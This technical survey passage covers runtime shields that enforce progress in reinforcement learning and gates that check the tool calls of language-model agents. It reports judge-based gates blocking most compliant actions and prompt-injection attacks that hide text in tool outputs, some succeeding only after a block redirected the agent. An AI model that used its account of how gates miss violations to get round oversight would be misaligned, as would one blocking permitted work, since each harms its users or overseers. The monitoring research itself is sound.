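A safety shield leaves progress to the learner, and no finite amount of training guarantees that the learner will make any. A shield can also push the agent towards its goal, but this requires a model of where each move leads, control over the agent's choices, and a winning strategy to fall back on, all of which a halting monitor lacks.

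In the same five-state model (0 start, 1 junction, 2 goal, 3 ledge, 4 fall), suppose the agent must visit state 2 infinitely often, written □◇2. One winning strategy is to cycle from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, which reaches the goal every third step. A shield could impose this strategy, but then training the agent would be pointless. It is harder to guarantee progress while leaving the agent as much freedom as possible.

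### Why progress has no most permissive strategy

A strategy can allow several moves and leave the choice to the agent. For safety, the most permissive winning strategy allows every move that stays in the winning region. No most permissive winning strategy exists for □◇2, because it would have to allow every finite wait at 0 and would then also allow an infinite wait.

The same problem arises in other games, as Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz showed in *Permissive strategies* in 2002. A strategy decides what to allow from the history so far, so if it allows every prefix of an infinite trace, it allows the whole trace. The infinite traces it allows therefore form a closed set, that is, a safety property. Bernet and colleagues prove that a most permissive winning strategy exists only if every trace that stays in the winning region wins, in which case the game is essentially a safety game.

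They settle for a strategy that allows everything the memoryless winning strategies allow. A memoryless strategy's choices depend only on the current state. For a goal like ours, their construction counts the steps the agent spends in other states and resets the count at the goal. The count may not exceed the number of other states. This limit excludes no memoryless winning strategy, because such a strategy never passes through the same state twice between visits to the goal. The five-state model has four other states, so the agent may wait at 0 for two steps and must then set out. The counter produces a safety game by replacing "again and again" with a deadline, which rules out some behavior that meets the original requirement, such as waiting three steps before each trip.

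### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, avoid fixing a deadline by placing conditions on the whole infinite trace. A strategy template can contain three kinds of condition:

- The agent never takes an *unsafe* move.
- The agent takes a *co-live* move only finitely often.
- If the agent visits the starting states of a *live group* of moves infinitely often, it takes moves from that group infinitely often.

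For a live group *H* with starting states src(*H*), the last condition is □◇src(*H*) → □◇*H*.

To build the template for □◇2, we first mark every move out of the winning region {0, 1, 2} as unsafe. We then work backwards from the goal, grouping the moves that bring the agent one step closer:

| Condition | Move |
|---|---|
| unsafe | 1 → 3 |
| live group | 1 → 2 |
| live group | 0 → 1 |

An agent that follows this template never leaves {0, 1, 2}, and every path through those states returns to 0 infinitely often. The agent therefore moves from 0 to 1 infinitely often, and from 1 to 2 infinitely often. The requirement needs no co-live moves, which are useful for persistence requirements such as "from some point on, never visit state 1", where 0 → 1 would be co-live.

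The template allows a wait of any finite length but not an endless one, because it restricts complete traces rather than listing the moves allowed at each step. In the five-state model it admits exactly the winning strategies, but other templates exclude some. Suppose an agent can go straight to its goal or through a room where the environment either sends it on to the goal or sends it back. The agent tries the room first, and goes straight to the goal only if the environment has just sent it back. This strategy always wins, but the template excludes it. The template requires the agent to take the direct move infinitely often, and the agent never makes that move if the environment always sends the agent on to the goal.

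In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than solving the game by standard methods. Templates are also easy to combine by imposing the conditions of both. These conditions can conflict, for example if one requirement makes a move live and another makes it co-live. The algorithm then looks for strategies that eventually avoid the state where the conflict occurs. It may miss a solution, but Anand and colleagues found that it always returned the full winning region on 1,400 benchmark games. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) extends templates to games with chance, and *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) to games in which both players move at once.

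A shield still needs a rule for when to intervene, and it can't wait for a violation, because no finite history violates a live-group condition. One solution is to alternate between all the moves that are neither unsafe nor co-live. In the five-state model, this takes the agent to the goal every seventh step, but it makes no use of what the agent has learned.

### Blending a learned policy with its obligations

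A learned policy often gives each action a probability instead of picking one outright. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, use this to apply pressure gradually. Their shields, called STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields), leave the policy itself unchanged and adjust its probabilities at each step. If the policy gives action *a* the probability μ(*a*), the shield first computes a weight:

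| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| unsafe | 0 |
| co-live | μ(*a*) − γ × (times the agent has taken *a*) |
| in live group *H* | μ(*a*) + γ × (visits to src(*H*) since the agent last took a move in *H*) |
| any other | μ(*a*) |

The enforcement parameter γ sets how fast the pressure grows. The shield replaces negative weights with 0 and scales the rest so that they sum to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ and rescales the rest.

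Suppose the policy has learned to wait at 0 and moves to 1 with probability 0.02. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, the shield changes that probability as follows:

| Waits since the last move to 1 | Weight of moving | Weight of waiting | Probability of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 35% |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 51% |
| 100 | 10.02 | 0.98 | 91% |
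| 970 | 97.02 | 0.98 | 100% |

In the last row, the probability of waiting has fallen to the threshold, so the shield removes that option. With the shield, the agent takes about five steps on average to leave state 0, instead of 50.

An operator can change γ during a run. For example, a robot might use a low γ while its battery is full, so that it follows its learned policy closely, and a high γ when it urgently needs to reach a charging station.

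### Certain progress and progress with probability one

A simpler shield might give the move from 0 to 1 a probability of 0.1 at every step. The expected wait is then 1/0.1 = 10 steps. The probability that the agent is still waiting after *n* steps is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35 per cent after 10 steps and about 1 in 38,000 after 100. This probability approaches zero, so the agent eventually leaves with probability one, but no finite number of steps is certain to be enough because the probability is never exactly zero. The trace in which the agent waits forever is still possible, although it has probability zero.

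STARs removes this possibility with the threshold. Anand and colleagues prove that the counter for a live group never exceeds the larger of 1 and

(1/θ − 1) / γ

With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01 this is 990, slightly above the 970 in our example because it has to hold for every policy. Without a threshold, the probability of moving would approach 1 but never reach it.

The certain bound can be far from typical behaviour. Suppose the policy also prefers to turn back at the junction, and gives 1 → 2 a probability of 0.02. In the worst case, the agent waits 970 times before each trip to the junction and turns back 970 times before it continues, so it needs almost 944,000 steps to visit the goal and return to 0. On average it needs about 32 steps, compared with 2,551 without the shield.

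The threshold removes the uncertainty that comes from the shield's own random choices, but the environment may be random too. Suppose wind sometimes blows the agent back to 0 when it heads from the junction to the goal. STARs can treat this in two ways:

- For *sure* satisfaction, it treats chance as an opponent. The wind could then blow the agent back every time, so no strategy is certain to reach the goal.
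- For *almost-sure* satisfaction, it keeps chance random. If each attempt has the same positive probability of success, endless attempts succeed infinitely often with probability one.

Both versions need only the list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. The guarantee holds only for runs that start in the winning region. It also requires the policy to give every action a nonzero probability, which a small adjustment can ensure.

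Progress with probability one is a weak guarantee by itself. Anand and colleagues point out that if a policy gives every action a fixed positive probability and the agent can get from any state to any other, the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability one, even without a shield. They note that such visits are extremely rare in practice. STARs adds control over how often they happen and, in the sure version, guarantees a minimum frequency.

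### Progress at almost no cost in reward

In the previous section's example of misleading rewards, a round trip to the goal earned −2 and waiting earned 0, so the best policy was to wait forever. If a shield forces one round trip every 1,000 steps on average, the agent loses 0.002 reward per step. With one trip every million steps, the loss is negligible, but the agent still visits the goal infinitely often.

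Anand and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any ε > 0, they can choose γ and θ so that the shielded policy's reward is within ε of the original policy's. The conditions depend on how the reward counts time:

- If later rewards count for less, every state must be in the winning region. Only the early steps then matter much, and a small γ barely changes them.
- If the reward is a long-run average, the agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, so that it can keep switching between collecting reward and visiting the goal. (Requirements more complex than "again and again" need a further condition.)

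The five-state model fails the first condition because the ledge and the fall lie outside the winning region. To fix this, Anand and colleagues suggest training the policy behind a safety shield, so that the policy is already optimal among those that stay in the region.

This closeness to the original reward is possible only because □◇2 has no deadline. A user who needs the goal visited every hour can't lower γ indefinitely.

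### Experiments

The first tests used FactoryBot, a set of 383 randomly generated square grids with walls and sides of 5 to 13 cells. A robot had learned to maximise its average reward without regard to a separate goal region. The shield then required it to visit that region repeatedly. The rewards lay 0.7 to 0.9 side lengths from the goal region in the 189 "far" grids and 0.1 to 0.2 side lengths from it in the 194 "close" grids. Each run started at a random position and lasted 100,000 steps.

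As γ increased, the robot visited the goal region more often and its reward fell further below the maximum. Both effects were steeper on the far grids, where each visit keeps the robot away from its rewards for longer. For comparison, Anand and colleagues made the robot's choices more random. At similar reward, the randomised robot visited the goal region much less often, and more randomness could not raise the frequency above a very low level. This is a weak comparison, since the randomised robot reaches the goal region only by accident. The closest earlier tool for enforcing progress was not publicly available.

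In the conference version, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) also tested how the method scales. In the cooking game *Overcooked-AI*, two agents had to keep producing soups that met extra recipe requirements. The models had 68,000 to 2.2 million states, and the one-time computation of the shield before the run took up to about an hour.

The third test, *LunarLander*, used a model that was plainly wrong. A simulated spacecraft with an eight-dimensional continuous state had learned to land safely, but not on any particular spot. The shield had to bring it down on a randomly placed helipad. Its model was a 60 × 60 grid of positions in which each thruster action moved the craft exactly one cell. Over 200 random starts, the results were:

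| Policy | Landed on the helipad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield (stay in the area, don't land off the pad) | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield could prevent wrong landings but did nothing to bring the craft to the helipad. STARs did much better, even with a crude model. But the guarantee doesn't apply when the model is wrong, and the craft still missed the helipad in 26 of the 200 runs.

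### When the model is wrong or the goal is blocked

A small error in the model can prevent the shield from enforcing progress. Suppose the move from the junction to the goal (1 → 2) is locked, but the model lists it as possible. The shield counts the agent's actions, not their results, so every failed attempt resets the counter, and the agent meets every condition in the template without ever reaching the goal.

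Even when the model is accurate, the environment may be able to block the goal. If a gatekeeper at the junction decides whether the agent continues to the goal or returns to 0, no strategy can guarantee even one visit. The winning region for □◇2 is empty, so STARs guarantees nothing. If the gatekeeper decides at random each time, with a fixed chance of opening the gate, the almost-sure version works.

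Actions can also fail during a run. If a failure is temporary, the shield ignores the missing action until it returns. If it is permanent, the shield marks the action as unsafe and relies on other moves in the same live group. In the five-state model, each live group has only one move, so if 0 → 1 fails permanently, an agent at 0 can never reach the goal.

Another approach is to change the requirement. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) presents a shield that adapts its specification, weakening goals only when necessary to keep progress achievable. In tests on a mine pump and the Atari game *Seaquest*, agents with this shield kept near-optimal reward and complied perfectly with the specification. But once the shield has weakened a goal, an agent can comply without achieving the original one.

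### Why the theorem about halting monitors still holds

The earlier theorem concerns monitors that decide from the past alone and can only halt the target. Such a monitor can't enforce □◇2 because halting an agent at 0 doesn't bring it closer to the goal. STARs can make the agent move to 1, and the model guarantees that the goal is then one move away.

STARs also gives up transparency. An agent that waits 5,000 steps before each trip to the goal satisfies □◇2, but with the settings above the shield forces it to leave after at most 970 waits. Anand and colleagues prove only that, for any chosen history length, some settings barely reduce the probability of the histories that can still satisfy the requirement. Longer histories may need a smaller γ, and no fixed setting that guarantees a bound on waiting leaves every valid trace unchanged.

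Unlike an edit automaton, a shield can't enforce R2 (an `ack` eventually follows every `req`) by holding requests back. It would have to be able to send the `ack` itself, and its model would have to be correct in treating this `ack` as an answer to the request.

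## 2023–2026: gates on the tool calls of language-model agents

A shield that enforces progress needs a model of what each action can lead to. Such a model is rarely available for a language-model agent that answers email or handles refunds, so most guardrails only check each action as the agent proposes it.

An agent of this kind combines a language model, which produces text, with tools, which are programs that can search a database, send a message or make a payment. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe how it works as a loop:

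1. The model reads the conversation so far and writes either a final reply or a tool call, such as `transfer(Ann, 60)`.
2. The surrounding software extracts the call and runs the tool.
3. The software adds the tool's output to the conversation, and the model reads it all again.

A gate is a monitor that acts just before the tool runs. It can allow the call, block it or replace it with another.

### Actions with data

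Ray models an action as a type with data attached, so `transfer(Ann, 60)` and `transfer(Bob, 70)` are different actions, and there are infinitely many of them. Suppose a policy says that no recipient may receive more than 100 dollars a day. The gate keeps a separate total for each recipient:

| Proposed call | Recipient's total so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `transfer(Ann, 60)` | 0 | allow |
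| `transfer(Bob, 70)` | 0 | allow |
| `transfer(Ann, 50)` | 60 | block |
| `transfer(Ann, 40)` | 60 | allow |

When the gate blocks a call, the trace records a no-op (⊥), which has no effect on the outside world. Ray deletes every no-op before judging the trace, so the trace here contains only the three transfers that went through. A block therefore never creates a bad prefix. The gate lets the agent continue after a block, whereas a halting monitor would have ended the run at the third call.

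Treating a block as a no-op leaves out its effects on the agent, which may receive an error message, lose time or change its plan. Ray analyses these effects separately.

### What a gate can enforce

The gate's decision depends on the effects so far, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, called predicates. One predicate might be whether an email contains personal data. We assume for now that the answers are always correct.

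Ray calls a prefix "good" if at least one continuation still satisfies the policy. This is a weaker condition than the one used for monitorability, where a good prefix guarantees satisfaction, so we will call such prefixes acceptable instead. The theorem says that a gate can enforce a nonempty policy, meaning one that at least one trace satisfies, if and only if

- the policy is a safety property, and
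- the gate's type of automaton can recognise the acceptable prefixes.

The automaton has finitely many control states, a few registers for storing data, and counters such as the totals for Ann and Bob. If the gate may be any program, the second condition is instead that a program can decide, using the predicates, whether a prefix is acceptable.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate. It works like a security automaton, except that when an action would make the prefix unacceptable, it blocks the action instead of halting the agent.

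Conversely, suppose a gate enforces the policy. The argument that limited halting monitors to safety properties still applies, because the gate must also decide from the past and the proposed action, and must leave compliant runs unchanged. The gate also serves as the recogniser, since a finite sequence of actions is acceptable exactly when the gate lets every action through unchanged. This is because transparency requires the gate to allow every acceptable prefix, and soundness requires it to intervene before a prefix becomes unacceptable.

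This direction requires soundness in the ordinary sense, meaning that the complete trace satisfies the policy. A gate that allows everything would enforce every liveness property under Ray's rule that a run is safe if it contains no bad prefix, because liveness properties have no bad prefixes.

Letting the gate decide at random doesn't help, because a gate that leaves each compliant run unchanged with probability one also allows every step of the violating trace with probability one.

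Enforcing a rule can be easier than analysing it. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can decide in general whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. A program can decide this for spending caps and similar rules, whose counters only go up and are compared only with constants.

### Payments and confirmations

Ray's example of a policy beyond a gate's reach is that every `pay` is eventually followed by a `confirm`. It has the same form as R2 (an `ack` eventually follows every `req`). Suppose a gate enforced it:

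1. In one run, the agent proposes `pay` and then `confirm`. This run complies, so transparency requires the gate to allow the `pay`.
2. In another run, the agent proposes `pay` and never proposes `confirm`. When the `pay` arrives, the gate has the same information as in the first run, so it allows the payment again.
3. The money has now left the account and the gate can't recall it. No `confirm` follows, so the trace violates the policy and the gate is not sound.

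Blocking the `pay` would prevent the violation in the second run, but it would also stop the compliant payment in the first.

An edit automaton can enforce the policy by holding the `pay` back, as it does with `req`, but only if the payment can wait. If a receipt number from the bank has to be included, the agent can't write the confirmation until the payment has gone through.

### Why replacing an action does not help

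A gate that can replace actions seems more powerful, since it could supply the missing `confirm` itself. There are three replacements it might try:

- It could replace `pay` with a different action, but this changes the compliant run.
- It could replace `pay` with an equivalent payment, but the money still leaves the account.
- It could allow the `pay` and turn a later action into `confirm`. But in the compliant run `pay check_balance confirm`, the gate would then have to leave `check_balance` alone, since the real confirmation may come next.

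If the agent proposes nothing after the payment, the gate has no action to replace. More generally, transparency forbids the gate from replacing any action in a compliant run, so the theorem's proof applies unchanged and the gate still enforces only safety properties.

Replacing an action instead of blocking it can still make a gate more useful. For example, the gate could remove personal data from an email and send the rest. Ray shows that if every wrongly rejected action has a safe replacement whose loss is at most a fraction ℓ of the loss from blocking, replacement reduces the expected loss from wrong rejections to at most ℓ times what it would be with blocking.

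### When a judge supplies the answers

A program can add up transfers without error, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires interpretation. Many guardrails use a judge, often a second language model, for such decisions. In Ray's experiments, the judge rates from 0 to 100 how likely a proposed action is to violate a policy, and the gate blocks the action if the rating reaches a threshold.

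Such a gate can make two kinds of error. A false block stops a compliant action, and a miss allows a violation. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but adds false blocks. For a single decision, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives the lowest rate of false blocks that any rule using the same information can achieve at a given rate of misses. A judge with more information might do better.

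Even a small miss rate adds up over many violations. If a gate misses each violation independently with probability β, the probability that at least one of *H* violations gets through is 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ. With β = 0.01 and *H* = 20, this is about 18 per cent.

### A valid certificate for blocking everything

An operator may want a guarantee that at most a fraction δ of runs will be unsafe. Ray obtains one by collecting *n* examples of violations, having the judge score them, and setting the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where

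*k* = ⌊(*n* + 1) δ / *H*⌋

and *H* is the maximum number of steps in a run. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples and future runs. It holds if violations in use are statistically like those in the examples, and it requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy.

With too few examples, *k* is 0. No score then qualifies as the threshold, so the gate blocks everything. It meets the guarantee because it never allows a violation. For δ = 5 per cent, avoiding this takes at least 19 examples for one-step runs and 399 for runs of 20 steps. A poor judge can lead to the same outcome even when *k* is positive. On 60 hand-labelled actions, with δ = 10 per cent and one-step runs, four sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model performed as follows:

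| Judge's size (parameters) | Violations missed | Compliant actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 6.9% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 3.8% | 4% |

The smallest judge could barely distinguish violations from compliant actions, so its gate was safe only because it blocked every action. The certificate limits missed violations but not the blocking of compliant actions.

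Ray also tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide text in tool outputs to divert an agent from its user's task. At δ = 5 per cent, the gates for all 23 judges blocked everything, because each half of the data contained too few violations to set a threshold. At 10 per cent, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of compliant instructions.

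### What a block does to the rest of the run

These error rates describe single decisions. During a run, the agent reacts to a block, and its reaction affects both safety and the number of compliant actions the gate blocks. Ray proves that records of unguarded runs aren't enough to predict these effects, using two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one system stops safely and the other proposes another action that may be a violation. To rule out every violation, the gate has to block once in the first system and twice in the second. If each blocked action has an even chance of being compliant, the second system loses twice as many compliant actions on average.

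Ray therefore reran a small agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Ray did 949 runs without a gate and 949 with each of two gates. One gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 50, and the other used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 70.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Runs with a successful attack | Tasks completed |
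|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge prevented most attacks, but only by blocking more than three-quarters of all calls. On the office tasks, no attack had succeeded even without a gate, yet this gate blocked 85 per cent of the calls and reduced task completion from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The smaller reduction in attacks with the 7B judge could be due to chance. Because the thresholds differed, the results don't show the effect of the judge's size.

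In a separate set of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray explains that in those 5 runs, a block led the agent to take different steps, during which an attack succeeded.

### Safe steps and unfinished tasks

Some agents respond to a block by finding another unsafe route. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce agent safety, highlights one study that tested agents that carry out transactions on customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. The gate blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and without a violation.

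The survey calls this gap the "verifier tax". To measure it, Dantas and colleagues recommend the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly while satisfying the safety property. A gate that blocks everything scores zero on any task that needs a tool. They caution that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study and needs replication, and they assign the lowest grade of certainty to seven of the nine main claims they assess.

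### Where the progress comes from

Other experiments with τ-bench tasks show that enforcement does not always reduce safe completion. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which checks each proposed call against formal rules, such as "before showing an order's details, identify the customer who placed it". Agent-C uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, and rejects the call if no continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules.

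The evaluation used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Conformance is the share of runs that followed the rules, and utility is the share that both followed the rules and completed the task.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
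| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Utility rose in every row. Part of the rise may come from how Kamath and colleagues measure utility, since they count a task as failed if an unguarded agent completes it by breaking a rule. The figures therefore don't show that agents finished more tasks overall. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, Agent-C had lower utility than an earlier rule-based guardrail called AgentSpec, which reached 38.7 per cent, though only 79.3 per cent of AgentSpec's runs followed the rules.

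Agent-C relies on the language model for progress. When it rejects a call, it has the model generate another. If the model's developer gives access to next-word probabilities, Agent-C can restart generation from the beginning of the rejected call. Otherwise it has to resend the whole prompt. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that reports an error, and this report is included in the model's input for its next step.

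Two comparisons support this explanation. With the small model Qwen3-8B, utility on the retail tasks was 42.1 per cent when Agent-C went back to the start of the call and 36.5 per cent when it sent the whole prompt again. Conformance was 100 per cent both times, so how Agent-C obtained the next proposal affected only progress. Progress also depended on the model. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in every retail run, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed almost twice as many tasks as Qwen3-8B.

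In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) report a similar pattern for a system called ContrAgent. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it returns the rule that applies and, where possible, what the agent should do instead. They tested it on customer-service procedures in seven domains, with 40 tasks in each. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks correctly refused.

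| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The language-model judge was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked so many permitted actions that agents completed only about a quarter of the permitted tasks. ContrAgent also lowered completion in healthcare, from 90 to 83 per cent. Xiao and colleagues explain that the blocked agent could have tried again but didn't; the gate had no way to make it retry.

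### Duties still open when the run ends

Both systems also accept rules that require a later action, such as "after opening a file, close it". Agent-C allows the agent to open the file because a later call could still close it. If the agent tries to finish without closing it, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error. Agent-C's proof of compliance covers only runs that end without this mark. Agent-C therefore detects that the agent left the file open, but doesn't guarantee that the file gets closed.

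ContrAgent treats the rule "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" in the same way. After a refund, the confirmation stays pending, and if the agent tries to end the session, ContrAgent reminds it to send the confirmation. If the agent still doesn't send it, the run counts as a failure. ContrAgent can also enforce a stricter rule, that the confirmation must be the agent's next action, by rejecting everything else. But as with Schneider's seller who has taken a payment, the agent can still stop without sending the confirmation.

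*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use "skills", packages of instructions and tools from outside suppliers. It blocks a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a required earlier step, and waits until the run ends to judge duties that a later action could still fulfil. After a block, the operator can stop the agent, ask the user, or restore the agent's isolated workspace to an earlier state and let the agent plan again. Restoring the workspace can undo a change to a file there, but not a payment that has already reached a bank.

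In tests on 152 recorded runs, VIGIL detected 69 of the 72 that contained violations and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 that did not. AgentSpec detected only 34 of the violations, many of which depended on what had happened several steps earlier. These tests measured detection, so they don't show how many tasks agents would complete with VIGIL in place.

VIGIL's errors show that a gate's guarantee depends on which actions it can observe and whether its rules match the intended policy. In one missed violation, an agent called a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. VIGIL received only the call to the script, not the steps inside it. In one false alarm, a language model had translated a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about any change, so VIGIL flagged a single rescheduled event.

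Li and colleagues also found a problem in skills published by the chip company NVIDIA. After a failed evaluation, the agent kept submitting the same job to expensive processors. Li and colleagues attribute this to a missing liveness specification, but also describe the gap as the lack of a limit on retries, which would be a safety property. A gate with a limit of five submissions could block the sixth and save its cost, but the evaluation would still be unfinished.
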